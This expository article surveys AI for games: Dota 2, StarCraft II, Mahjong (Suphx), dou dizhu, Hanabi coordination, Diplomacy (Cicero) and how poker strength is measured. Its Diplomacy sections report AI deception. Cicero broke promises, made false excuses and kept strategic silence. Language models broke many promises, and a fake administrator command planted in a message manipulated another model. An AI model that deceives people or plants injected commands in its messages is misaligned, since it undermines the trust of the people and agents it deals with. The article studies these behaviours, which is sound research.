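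In the Arena trial, the first human win came after 459 games, and one team won ten in a row. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes that team's method. The players avoided team fights and attacked along different paths at the same time. They used invisibility to escape ambushes and to strike buildings, and bought items that damage buildings quickly, because the program was slow to defend its base. They also kept the program's computer-controlled soldiers away from the human team's base, where buildings are much harder to damage without those soldiers.

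Brockman told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that defeats hand-written bots. This is partly fair, since the players who beat the program were highly rated and few of them could do it repeatedly. But ten wins in a row with one plan show that the program had a weakness skilled players could reliably use. The program also could not adapt during the event, because OpenAI had switched off its learning, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*.

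There is less evidence about how people beat AlphaStar. After the ten losses, MaNa said he had realised how much his play depended on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. In October 2019, with the camera and the stricter limit in place, he said he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

### Inference or execution

Both projects showed that policy gradient methods can learn over very long games, and the experiment with different horizons supports this directly. The results for large action spaces need more qualification. AlphaStar relied on guidance from human games to handle 10²⁶ possible actions. OpenAI Five started from random play, but it had shaped rewards, and scripts made some of its strategic choices.

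The wins are much weaker evidence of skill with hidden information. A player who cannot see the enemy army has to infer where it is and what it is meant to do. A program with excellent control of its units can survive a wrong guess that would make a person lose the game, so a win does not show how good the program's guesses were. Neither team reported how accurately its program located unseen units, or how much stronger it would have been with the whole map visible. Berner and colleagues examined the contents of OpenAI Five's memory, but they tested it for predictions of future events, such as which buildings would fall and who would win.

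OpenAI Five's input also helped it remember enemy heroes that had disappeared from view, by keeping their last known details and the time since each was last visible. During training, OpenAI traced the effects of the network's memory back over only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds, so training did not directly teach the network to store a fact that would become useful a minute later.

DeepMind's experiments with AlphaStar show how much hidden information matters in training. Because the opponent's hidden units made it much harder to judge which actions had been good, DeepMind let AlphaStar's value estimate use the opponent's observations during training. The policy that chose the actions never saw them. In a test against a fixed set of opponents, the program won 82% of its games when it trained with this extra information and 22% without it.

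## Mahjong and other card games with several players and much luck

In StarCraft II and Dota 2, precise control of units can make up for a bad guess about what the enemy is hiding. Precise control doesn't help in Mahjong, because a turn consists mainly of choosing one tile to discard, which a person can do as precisely as a program. But luck decides many rounds, and each player has three opponents who are also competing with each other.

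### How Japanese Mahjong works

The 136 tiles come in 34 kinds, with four copies of each. Players hold 13 tiles and take turns drawing and discarding one. A winning hand has a pair and four groups, each usually three identical tiles or three consecutive numbers in one suit. It must also contain at least one of about 40 scoring patterns, which largely determine its value.

Players can claim another player's discard to complete a group or to win. All three opponents lose points if the winner drew the last tile, but only the discarder does if the winner claimed it. When discarding, players must therefore weigh improving their own hand against the risk of giving an opponent a tile they need. Each player starts the game with 25,000 points, and only the final ranking after 8 to 12 rounds counts.

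### Why the methods used for poker don't carry over

In Mahjong, any of the three opponents may claim a discard, which changes whose turn comes next. Li and colleagues, who built the program Suphx at Microsoft Research Asia, found so many possible paths between two decisions by the same player that they ruled out both CFR and the tree search used in Go. The obstacle is mainly size, since a game tree can include each possible claim as an extra decision to claim or pass. These decisions multiply the size of a tree whose information sets are already far larger than those of hold'em.

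Even a computer that could handle a tree of this size would not have the guarantee that equilibrium play gives in two-player poker. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and if one differs from the other two, that player pays each of them a chip. When all three choose at random, each averages zero and nobody can gain by changing policy alone, so this is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for all three to always show heads. If player 1 follows the first equilibrium and the others follow the second, player 1 differs from them half the time and loses an average of one chip per round. This happens even though all three are following equilibrium policies and the other two need not have agreed to cooperate.

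In Mahjong, what one opponent loses by a mistake may also go to another opponent. Pluribus's developers aimed only to beat strong players in practice. According to Yin and colleagues, Suphx's developers also cared little about equilibrium.

### Suphx and the choice of reward

Suphx has five neural networks. One chooses discards, and the others decide whether to claim tiles for each kind of group or to declare riichi, a bet made when the hand is one tile from winning. Li and colleagues first trained all five to imitate strong players on Tenhou, the Japanese Mahjong site. After training on 15 million examples, the discard network predicted the human choice 76.7% of the time. They then improved only the discard network by reinforcement learning, using a policy gradient method and self-play. The other four continued to imitate people, and a fixed rule decided when to declare a win.

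To train the discard network, they had to decide what to reward. The final result says little about which of the 8 to 12 rounds the program played well, while the score for a round can reward the wrong decision. Consider a player who enters the last round 20,000 points ahead of the second-placed player. On Tenhou, a player at the top grade, 10 dan, gains 75 ranking points for finishing first and 30 for second, and loses 180 for fourth. Suppose the leader has two options:

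- Attacking wins 5,000 points 40% of the time. It also has a 10% chance of giving the second-placed player a 12,000-point hand, which would cost the leader first place. Otherwise nothing changes.
- Defending costs 500 points on average but never loses first place.

Attacking averages 0.4 × 5,000 − 0.1 × 12,000 = +800 points in the round, compared with −500 for defending. But it averages only 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 30 = 70.5 ranking points, compared with 75 for defending. A program that learns from round scores will therefore attack when it should defend.

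Li and colleagues dealt with this through global reward prediction. They trained a second network, Φ, on the records of top players to predict a game's final reward from the rounds so far, using information such as the scores and who is dealer. The program's reward for a round is the change in that prediction:

reward for round k = Φ(rounds 1 to k) − Φ(rounds 1 to k − 1)

If Φ predicts 72 before the last round, the leader receives a reward of 75 − 72 = 3 for keeping first place, whether by defending successfully or by winning the round. Losing first place gives a reward of −42. Over a whole game, the rewards add up to the last prediction minus the first, so with an accurate predictor, the program has no reason to collect points that do not improve its final position. The shaped rewards in OpenAI Five lacked this property.

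Li and colleagues examined one last round in which the version trained on round scores had a large lead but discarded a dangerous tile to try to win the round. The version trained with Φ discarded a tile that another player had just discarded safely, and finished first. The predictor still cannot distinguish skill from the luck of the starting hand, so Li and colleagues suggest giving less reward for winning a round with an easy one.

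### Oracle guiding

A discard may turn out badly only because an opponent happened to hold the wrong tiles, so a program that cannot see those tiles learns slowly. Li and colleagues therefore began reinforcement learning with an "oracle" that could see every player's tiles and the undrawn tiles in the wall. They did not simply train a normal program to copy it, because a player without that information could not imitate its choices. Instead, they gradually removed the hidden information from the oracle's own input:

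input at training step t = [xₙ, δₜxₒ]

Here xₙ is what a player may legally see and xₒ is the hidden information. Each entry of δₜ is 1 with probability γₜ and 0 otherwise. During training γₜ falls from 1 to 0, so by the end the program sees only what a normal player sees. Li and colleagues then trained it further with a tenth of the learning rate, and discarded examples in which the current policy differed too much from the one that produced them. Without these two precautions, training became unstable and brought no further improvement.

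Several versions of the program played the same million games against three copies of a weak imitation program to test each component. Reinforcement learning on round scores improved on imitation, adding reward prediction improved the results again, and adding oracle guiding improved them further. With a million games, luck in the deals is unlikely to explain this order. But the test does not show how much results vary between training runs, or whether the gains would be as large against strong opponents.

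The last component adapts the policy to the starting hand. Suphx keeps its own 13 tiles fixed, deals the others at random 100,000 times, and plays out each deal with four copies of itself. Each copy uses only the information available to a player in its seat, which avoids the strategy fusion described earlier. Suphx then adjusts its network based on the results, uses the adjusted network for one round, and goes back to the original. In tests on a few hundred starting hands, the adapted version beat the unadapted one 66% of the time. The adaptation was too slow for Tenhou's time limits, so Suphx did not use it online.

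### What the Tenhou results measure

Tenhou reports a long-term average called stable rank. In the room where Suphx played, first place earns 75 ranking points, second earns 30, third earns nothing, and fourth costs a player of dan d a total of 30 + 15d. Stable rank is the value of d at which a player's gains and losses cancel. If n₁, n₂ and n₄ are the numbers of first, second and fourth places, then

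75n₁ + 30n₂ = (30 + 15d)n₄, so d = (5n₁ + 2n₂)/n₄ − 2

(Li and colleagues' table of the site's rules gives 50 and 20 points for first and second, but only 75 and 30 fit their formula and results.)

| Player | Games | First places | Fourth places | Rounds in which the player discarded a winning tile | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakuuchi, an earlier program | 30,516 | 28.0% | 22.4% | 12.2% | 6.59 |
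| NAGA, an earlier program | 9,649 | 25.6% | 21.1% | 11.4% | 6.64 |
| Top human players, pooled | 8,031 | 28.0% | 20.5% | Not reported | 7.46 |
| Suphx | 5,760 | 29.3% | 18.7% | 10.1% | 8.74 |

If the games are independent, these placings imply a standard error of about 0.4 dan for Suphx and 0.3 for the human players, so luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 1.3. About two-thirds of the gap comes from Suphx finishing fourth less often. Suphx won 22.8% of its rounds, slightly less than Bakuuchi's 23.1%, but it less often discarded a tile that completed an opponent's hand. Its advantage over Bakuuchi therefore came more from defence than from completing hands.

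The comparison with human players has two weaknesses. Tenhou reserves its top room for humans of 7 dan and above, so Suphx played in the room below, which admits anyone from 4 dan. The human figure pools games that 10-dan players played in that same room after reaching that rank. They played there only occasionally, and none had enough games for a reliable individual rating. More than 100 players have reached 10 dan, and the best of them may be well above the group's average. Li and colleagues also place Suphx above 99.99% of ranked players, but that figure is based on the highest grade each player has ever reached, which a lucky run can raise.

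Suphx's defensive style also suits Tenhou's scoring, which punishes fourth place heavily, but professional leagues score differently. In a University of Tokyo poster, *深層強化学習を用いた麻雀AI に関する研究* (research on Mahjong AI using deep reinforcement learning), training a program on online scoring reduced its fourth places, while training it on professional scoring increased its first places. According to interviews described in IPA's *麻雀プロのための AI牌譜解析ツール*, a Japanese report on an analysis tool for professionals, the mismatch between online and professional scoring was one reason professionals made little use of existing programs.

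A Mahjong player can often find a safe tile by looking at what others have discarded, so Suphx's success at avoiding dangerous discards does not show that it could work out an opponent's hand. The Tokyo poster reports criticism that Mahjong programs are poor at estimating hidden hands, a skill that strong human players use to gain an advantage.

### Mahjong after Suphx

In July 2023, the Chinese company Tencent announced that its program LuckyJ had reached 10 dan on Tenhou after 1,321 games. TechNode's *Tencent's Mahjong AI sets new gaming record on international mahjong platform* (2023) reports that Suphx had needed 5,373 games to reach the same rank and NAGA had needed 26,598. LuckyJ's stable rank was 10.68. If that figure comes from the 1,321 games, its standard error is about one dan, so LuckyJ was very probably stronger than the pooled human players, but its lead over Suphx is less certain.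 Tencent also reported that LuckyJ had beaten six professionals in invitational matches under Chinese official rules.

Most strong Mahjong programs still start from human play. Nishimori, Okano and colleagues (2026) report in *Mahjax* that this is true of NAGA and of Mortal, an open-source framework for training Mahjong programs. The openly available *TanyaoDojo* networks also learned from game records, taken from Tenhou's top room. AlphaZero learned chess and Go without human games, but nobody has yet shown that a program can reach the top level of Japanese Mahjong that way.

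The Mahjax simulator is intended to make such an attempt affordable. It runs thousands of games in parallel on graphics processors, replacing much of the branching in the rules with matrix operations. Playing random moves on eight of these processors, it reaches a million steps per second under Tenhou's rules and two million under a simplified version. That is more than ten times the speed of Mortal's simulator.

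In a much more modest training test, Nishimori and colleagues first trained a network on 500,000 decisions by a rule-based program, then improved it with PPO for 100 million steps. The improved network's average placing against three copies of the original was better than the 2.5 expected of equal players. But each game lasted only one round, so the test did not include the leader's problem that reward prediction was meant to solve. The run took 5.8 hours on one processor, or about 4,800 steps per second, which suggests that running and updating the network now takes far more time than simulating the game.

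### Dou dizhu and its 27,472 plays

The Chinese card game dou dizhu adds cooperation between players. One player, the landlord, receives three extra cards and plays against two peasants. Players take turns trying to beat the previous play with a higher one, usually of the same type. The first to run out of cards wins, and if that player is a peasant, both peasants win. The peasants cannot see each other's cards or discuss them, so they can communicate only through what they play.

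DouDizhu has 27,472 possible plays, including single cards, pairs, sequences and triples with an unrelated card attached. Grouping similar plays is risky, because giving up the wrong attached card may break a sequence the player needs later. *DeltaDou* (2019), the first program to reach the level of top human players, relied on search and some hand-written rules, and took two months to train.

*DouZero* (Zha, Xie and colleagues, 2021) used a much simpler method. The program plays a game to the end, then trains a network to predict the final result from each situation and the play chosen there. During training it makes the play with the highest predicted result 99% of the time and a random one otherwise. Because the network receives the play as a grid of cards, learning that three kings with a 3 worked well also helps it judge three jacks with a 3. Starting from random play on a single server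 with four graphics processors, DouZero overtook DeltaDou within ten days, and it won 58.6% of games in the final test.

In the small bluffing game, a player who always makes the highest-valued choice is exploitable. DouZero has the same weakness in principle, since it does not deliberately randomise. Nobody knows how much an opponent could gain from this, because DouDizhu is too large a game for exploitability to be calculated. DouZero beat the existing programs, but they had not been trained to exploit its weaknesses.

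*PerfectDou* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) returned to policy gradients and, like AlphaStar, gave hidden information only to the value estimate used in training. Suphx's policy, by contrast, was trained first with the hidden tiles as input and then without them. PerfectDou's training also used intermediate rewards based on how many plays each side needed to empty its hands, calculated from everyone's cards. PerfectDou won 54.3% of games against DouZero after a quarter as many training steps.

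Yang and colleagues also trained versions without some of these components for a billion steps each, and tested them against the fully trained DouZero.

| Value estimate sees all hands | Intermediate rewards | Games won | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 52.4% | +0.014 |
| No | Yes | 48.6% | −0.057 |
| Yes | No | 54.0% | −0.201 |
| No | No | 34.6% | −0.709 |

Basing the value estimate on every player's hand seems to matter little when the program also receives intermediate rewards, but those rewards use the hidden cards too. Without the intermediate rewards, including every hand raises the win rate from 34.6% to 54.0%. The version with the highest win rate still lost points on average. Bombs, such as four cards of the same rank, double the stakes, so a program can win most of its games and still lose points overall if it loses the games with higher stakes.

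In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) identified a source of noise in this kind of training. Suppose player 1 bluffs with the queen in the small poker game and player 2 calls two-thirds of the time. The bluff wins one chip or loses two, for an average of −1. Even if the value estimate is exactly −1, the usual learning signal includes a surprise of +2 when player 2 folds and −1 when player 2 calls. Part of that surprise counts towards the score for player 1's bluff, though it comes only from player 2's randomising. In many single-player tasks this noise fades as the policy settles on one action, but here it persists because player 2 has to keep randomising at equilibrium.

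The usual signal, which OpenAI Five also used, compares each outcome with V, the predicted value of the situation. Fan and Farina instead compare it with Q, the predicted value of the action actually taken:

δ⁺ = r + V(next state) − Q(state, action)

If the predictions are exact, δ⁺ is zero whether player 2 calls or folds. Computing V requires averaging Q over all available actions, so the program splits each dou dizhu play into smaller steps with at most 35 choices. After 55 hours of training on four graphics processors, with no intermediate rewards, it beat PerfectDou by 0.152 points per game over 100,000 deals, with a standard error of 0.004.

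DouZero and PerfectDou trained without the bidding that normally decides who becomes landlord. *AlphaDou* (2024) added bidding to the training because bids reveal information about players' hands.

### Whether the peasants cooperate

In one recorded game, DouZero helped its partner with a tactic nobody had programmed. Its partner, the other peasant, had one card left, and DouZero's network valued leading a 3 at 0.971 and leading a 4 at 0.808, where 1 is a certain win. The partner could beat a 3 with any higher card, but could not beat a 4 if its last card was also a 4.

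Yang and colleagues tested cooperation more directly by pairing peasants from different programs. Two DouZero peasants won 0.375 points per game from a PerfectDou landlord. Replacing one with PerfectDou raised this to 0.448, and replacing both raised it to 0.606. The second replacement added about twice as many points as the first, and the same happened against a DouZero landlord. The gains in win rate were more even, at 2.8 and 3.5 percentage points. They conclude that PerfectDou is the better partner. The points also suggest that PerfectDou's strength as a peasant depends partly on having a partner that trained with it and plays the same way.

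PerfectDou also played 1,260 games with skilled human players and won 62.5% of them. In some games it played against a human landlord, and in others a human was one of the peasants. But peasants have an advantage when programs assign the roles at random, and two PerfectDou peasants beat a PerfectDou landlord about 61% of the time. Because the 62.5% win rate pools both arrangements, it does not show how much of the program's success came from its role or how well it cooperated with a human partner.

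## Hanabi and Diplomacy as tests of cooperation and negotiation

In dou dizhu, a PerfectDou peasant seems to play best beside a partner that trained with it, but a player can still win many hands through good cards and timing. In the card game Hanabi, all the players share one score, so a partner who misreads a signal can ruin the game. In the board game Diplomacy, seven rivals negotiate in private, and none can get far without help from another. The best move in either game depends on how the other players will interpret it. A program that trains only with copies of itself learns how those copies interpret a move, but people may interpret it differently.

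### Hanabi and its hints

Hanabi has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see every hand except their own. The team builds one stack per colour, in ascending order, and scores a point for each card in the stacks, up to 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight shared tokens on a hint. A hint identifies all the cards of one colour or one number in another player's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero.

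Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell players both the colour and the number of all 25 cards they need. Good players therefore use hints to convey more than their literal meaning. If someone points out a single red card, its holder can assume it is playable, since there would be little other reason to mention it. In a move called the finesse, one hint gets two cards played. Player 1 tells player 3 about a 2 that cannot be played yet because the 1 of that colour is missing. Player 2, whose turn comes between theirs, sees that player 3 is about to play the 2 too early, infers that player 1 must be counting on someone to prevent the mistake, and plays the missing 1 from their own hand without having seen it.

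Bard and colleagues argue that this makes Hanabi a different kind of test from poker or Go. Unlike in two-player poker, policies from different equilibria may not work well together, even though all the players want the same result. Some equilibria are also poor. If nobody gives meaningful hints and everyone ignores hints, no player can improve the team's result by changing strategy alone.

After 20 billion steps of training, the best run of one reinforcement learning method averaged 22.73 points in two-player Hanabi games with itself, close to the 22.99 of a hand-written program. But when programs from ten separate runs of this method played with each other, scores fell sharply, in some cases almost to zero. One program used colour hints to mean that the partner's fourth card was safe to discard, while another used the choice of colour to show which card to play.

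### Two teams with opposite codes

A smaller game shows how this happens. Player A sees player B's card, which is equally likely to be good or bad, and B must play or discard it without looking. The team earns one point if B plays a good card or discards a bad one, and nothing otherwise. A can say "red" or "blue", but neither word describes the card.

Suppose one team learns to say "red" for a good card and "blue" for a bad one, and another team learns the opposite. Each team earns a point every time. If a player from the first team gives hints to a player from the second, the second player discards every good card and plays every bad one, and they earn nothing. Nothing in the game favours either code, so chance early in training determines which one a team learns.

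*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) addresses the problem of cooperating with an unfamiliar partner. In zero-shot coordination, developers may agree on a learning method in advance, but they train their programs separately and then have them play together without practice. Cross-play estimates how well this works by pairing programs from separate training runs.

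Their method, other-play, changes what training maximises. Let J be the team's average score and φ a relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged, such as swapping red and blue:

self-play: maximise J(π₁, π₂)

other-play: maximise the average over all φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Suppose that A can also show B the card, but the team loses 0.2 points for it. Agents trained by self-play never learn to do this, because a code earns 1 point and showing the card earns only 0.8. Other-play swaps the two colours for the partner in half the training games, so every code averages 0.5 and showing the card becomes the best choice. Two teams trained separately this way could exchange players and still earn 0.8.

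Hu and colleagues used the 120 ways of rearranging Hanabi's five colours. They trained 12 programs with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random starting point. Some programs also learned to predict whether each of their own cards could be played or safely discarded.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
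| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, but the cross-play scores differ enormously. Card prediction alone helped more than other-play alone, so the best result is not due to other-play alone. Rearranging the colours leaves some private codes intact. For example, one program trained with other-play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

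Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an other-play program and one with a self-play program. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play program and 9.15 with the self-play program. The other-play program did better in 15 of 20 comparisons on the same deck and worse in three. But the self-play program had scored 20.99 in cross-play with programs that differed only in their random starting points, so good cross-play within one method does not ensure good play with humans.

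### Partners that play like people

Later methods nearly closed the gap between self-play and cross-play scores. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) trains a program to interpret its partner's actions as if they came from a fixed reference policy, which prevents private codes from developing. In three-player Hanabi, the simplest version of this method scored 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play, while other-play scored 23.98 and 17.36.

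Cross-play usually pairs runs of the same code, although independent developers would write their own. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this matters using other-play in Yokai, another cooperative card game. Programs from 11 variants of the code averaged 4.89 with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from other variants. Pairing runs of the same code therefore seems reasonable for this method and game, but all the partners used other-play.

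Experiments with people are expensive and difficult to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained stand-ins on records of human Hanabi games. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, used these stand-ins and a second partner, Will-Hanabi, which follows a published set of conventions that many experienced players use. They also tried a new way of making a Hanabi program, in which a language model had two hours to write a policy as code, test it in self-play and revise it. The model was told to make the policy work with unfamiliar partners. The finished code then played without the language model.

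| Two-player program | Self-play | Cross-play | With stand-ins trained on human games | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with extra randomness in training | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Code by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Code by Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
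| Neural network guided by code from GPT-6 Astra, given the conventions | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The first program cooperates almost perfectly with separately trained versions of itself and very badly with both human-like partners. Its training runs all arrive at the same conventions, which people don't use. The last program combines the two approaches by learning through self-play with a penalty for departing from the moves that the written code would choose. It scores higher with Will-Hanabi than Will-Hanabi does with a copy of itself (21.05).

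The language models had an advantage because their training data included material about Hanabi. When Chirra and colleagues tested four of them on the game's conventions, they earned 83% to 89% of the available points. This prior knowledge is fair preparation for playing with people, who also rely on shared knowledge, but it makes the comparison with programs trained from scratch uneven. No people took part, so the game scores measure only how well these programs play with imitations of people.

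Language models have also improved at choosing Hanabi moves directly. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) still described them as far from solving the game. Chirra and colleagues cite a best earlier two-player score of 17.5 for language-model methods, compared with up to 21.93 for their written policies. (The makers of the Stratego program Ataraxos have also applied their learning method to Hanabi, without a language model.)

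### Diplomacy and the limits of self-play

Each Diplomacy player controls a European power before the First World War and tries to capture a majority of the map's supply centres. Every turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players. Everyone then reveals their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, so players constantly ask for and promise help, but nothing obliges them to keep a promise. The board is fully visible, but players hide their plans and what they have told each other.

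In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, a program that plays the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation in English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* why they could not rely on pure self-play. An earlier self-play program was superhuman in a two-player version of the game but did poorly against several people, even without conversation, because it had not learned what human allies expect. Self-play had worked for six-player poker, perhaps because poker players have few opportunities to cooperate. Conversation makes the problem worse, because programs that learn to talk only to each other can develop a language that nobody else understands.

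### How Cicero connected talk to plans

Bakhtin and colleagues built Cicero's dialogue model by further training a language model with 2.7 billion parameters on 12.9 million messages from about 40,000 human games. They labelled each message with an "intent", the moves it implied for the sender and the recipient, and trained the model to write messages that matched a given intent. During a game, a separate planning system supplied the intents. Experts judged 93% of the resulting messages consistent with the program's plan, compared with 76% for a model that was given neither the plan nor the state of the board.

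The planning system predicted what the other players would do. Imitating human records was too unreliable for this, and assuming that everyone plays to win would ignore human habits. Cicero used a compromise, in which each player wants a good result but also pays a penalty for departing from typical human play. The probability of an action a is then proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

where τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose the action after the same conversation, Q(a) is its expected result, and λ sets how strongly the prediction stays anchored to human play. Suppose that people in a certain position keep a promise 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time, and that attacking is worth one unit more. With λ = 10, the predicted chance of an attack is 11%. It rises to 23% with λ = 1 and to 86% with λ = 0.25.

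Messages can affect Cicero's plan by changing τ. If England offers to withdraw a fleet, Cicero assigns a higher probability to a withdrawal, unless England would gain a lot by breaking its word. Self-play training used the same kind of penalty, so Cicero learned the value of positions from games that resembled human ones. When choosing its own final move, Cicero used a very small λ, which left it much freer to depart from human habits.

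From August to October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people, who did not know a program was taking part. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. Comparing its score with its opponents' average slightly overstates its lead, because Cicero's high score lowers that average. If the seven scores in a game add up to 100%, an even share is 14.3%, but the other six players must average 12.4% when Cicero averages 25.8%. Conversations lasted only five minutes per turn, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that longer negotiations would have been harder for Cicero.

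### Tactics or persuasion

The league result does not show how much of Cicero's success came from talking. To find out, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games between Cicero and people who knew they might be talking to a program. Cicero won 20 of them. But copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if everyone had been equally strong. Supply centre counts are better evidence of its tactical skill, because Cicero finished with more centres on average than the human players did, whichever of the seven countries it played.

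Before each round of talks, the human players entered the moves they planned to make. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted a persuasion attempt as successful if the recipient then made a suggested move that was not in their original plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero succeeded in 10.9%. Some of this gap may be because players distrusted a program, since they became good at identifying Cicero as the game went on.

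They also had copies of Cicero play each other in 180 games, with three able to send messages and four silent. Sending messages about moves gained a player an estimated 0.2 supply centres compared with sending random messages, and the margin of error included zero. Playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8. This supports the view that tactics mattered most, although it measures only how much Cicero gained from talking to copies of itself. A person might have been more willing to cooperate with a player who answered messages than with a silent one.

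### Whether Cicero deceived people

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive AI systems, disputes this and accuses Cicero of "premeditated deception". In one of the survey's examples, Cicero, playing France, promised an alliance it did not intend to keep. In another, it attacked Russia after a non-aggression agreement. Cicero also implied to another player that it had a girlfriend.

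Cicero's design explains how both sides can find support in the same games. The program based its messages on the moves it planned for the current turn, but it revised the plan after every message it sent or received. Cicero could therefore make a promise that matched its plan and break it an hour later. Nothing in the system held Cicero to long-term promises, and basing messages on planned moves did not prevent false remarks about its personal life.

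Cicero could also mislead people by staying silent. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop it, describes this in Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*. When Cicero planned to attack someone, its dialogue model wrote honest messages about the plan, but a filter blocked them because they would have hurt Cicero's position. On the next turn, Cicero would often apologise for not having seen the other player's message in time. People usually accepted the excuse, at least the first time. Zijlstra maintains that Cicero generally did not lie about its moves, because players who frequently lie lose everyone's trust.

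The available measurements support that narrower claim. Wongkamjan and colleagues detected broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of messages between people, though about half of the cases their detector flagged were false alarms. Players still suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, twice the rate for human messages. "Largely honest" therefore fairly describes what Cicero wrote about its next moves, but not its conduct as a whole, which included false excuses and strategic silence.

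A program can also deceive without words. Zijlstra recalls a game without conversation in which Diplodocus, another Meta program, repeatedly supported his units when doing so had no tactical use. He took this as an offer of friendship and left himself a little exposed, and Diplodocus immediately attacked.

### Language models at the Diplomacy table

Cicero needed a specialised planner and tens of thousands of human games. *DipLLM* (2025) instead adapted a general language model to the version of Diplomacy without conversation. The model played one country against six copies of an opposing program and averaged a score of 23.0% across a group of opponents that included Cicero. None of the programs used search in this test, so Cicero played below full strength.

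In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had language models play the full game without special training. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. OpenAI's o3 did best, and larger models generally outperformed smaller ones. Forcefully telling Devstral-Small to attack instead of holding its positions raised its wins as France from three games in ten to nine in ten. A model that can plan well may therefore score low because it received poor instructions.

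Duffy and colleagues also used a language model to check whether four models kept their promises. The models broke 35% to 51% of them, with the highest rate for promises to support another player's unit. These figures probably overstate deliberate betrayal. Failing to act counted as breaking a promise, and the game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid, so some broken promises may have been mistakes.

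In a separate test, a model playing Turkey had to win over six hostile neighbours, all played by Mistral-Small. Lying worked 11% of the time. A fake administrator command inserted into a diplomatic message worked 31% of the time and improved relations more than twice as much as the best honest or dishonest argument. A model can therefore gain allies in Diplomacy by exploiting another model's tendency to follow instructions, which would not work on a human player.

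## How strength is measured, and why beating people is not the same as being hard to beat

A match result is an average over the games played, and luck can distort it. Even without luck, it measures a program's strength only against the opponents it faced. Poker researchers have worked on both problems since about 2006, first by using statistics to remove luck from the results and later by searching for the opponent a program handles worst.

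### How many hands a small edge needs

If the result of one hand has a standard deviation of s, the average over n hands has a standard error of s/√n, which is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. To differ from zero at 95% confidence, a measured edge has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, so the number of hands needed is

n = (1.96 × s / edge)²

Professionals aim for an edge of 50 mbb per hand, or 0.05 big blinds. With a standard deviation of 10 big blinds per hand, distinguishing that edge from zero at 95% confidence takes (1.96 × 10 / 0.05)², or about 154,000 hands. A match of that length would still miss a real 50 mbb edge half the time, because the measured edge falls below the true one in half of such matches. Detecting it four times in five takes about 314,000 hands.

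A standard deviation of ten big blinds per hand is low for no-limit hold'em. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports about 13 over a million hands of a program playing itself. At that level, the number of hands needed rises from 154,000 to 259,000, and an 80,000-hand match like Claudico's has a standard error of about 46 mbb, nearly as large as the edge professionals aim for.

### Taking luck out of the results

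The simplest way to reduce the effect of luck is to play each deal twice with the cards swapped, as in the Polaris match. But the two hands diverge as soon as the players bet differently, and swapping the cards doesn't reduce the luck in the players' own random choices. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) combined duplicate deals with averaging over the hands a program might have held. This shrank the confidence intervals by only about 20%, which means the same precision would take about 36% fewer hands.

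A second approach corrects each result for luck. A method from 2006 subtracted an estimate of how much the cards had helped, and one from 2008 averaged over the hands a player could have held. AIVAT combines these methods and also corrects for luck in the random choices of any player whose policy the testers know, usually the program.

The bluffing game shows how this works. Suppose a program plays player 1 at equilibrium, always betting the ace and betting the queen a third of the time. Its raw results range from −2 to +2 chips. After a bet and a call, AIVAT ignores which card the program held and averages over both cards that could have made the bet. Three bets in four come from the ace, so the average is ¾ × 2 − ¼ × 2 = 1 chip. A bet and a fold is also worth 1. A check always comes from the queen and is worth −1. The program bets two-thirds of the time, so before it acts it can expect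 ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 1 = 1/3 of a chip. AIVAT adds the difference between this expectation and the estimated value of the action the program chose:

after a bet: 1 + (1/3 − 1) = 1/3

after a check: −1 + (1/3 + 1) = 1/3

Every hand now scores exactly 1/3 of a chip, which is the program's true average against any opponent.

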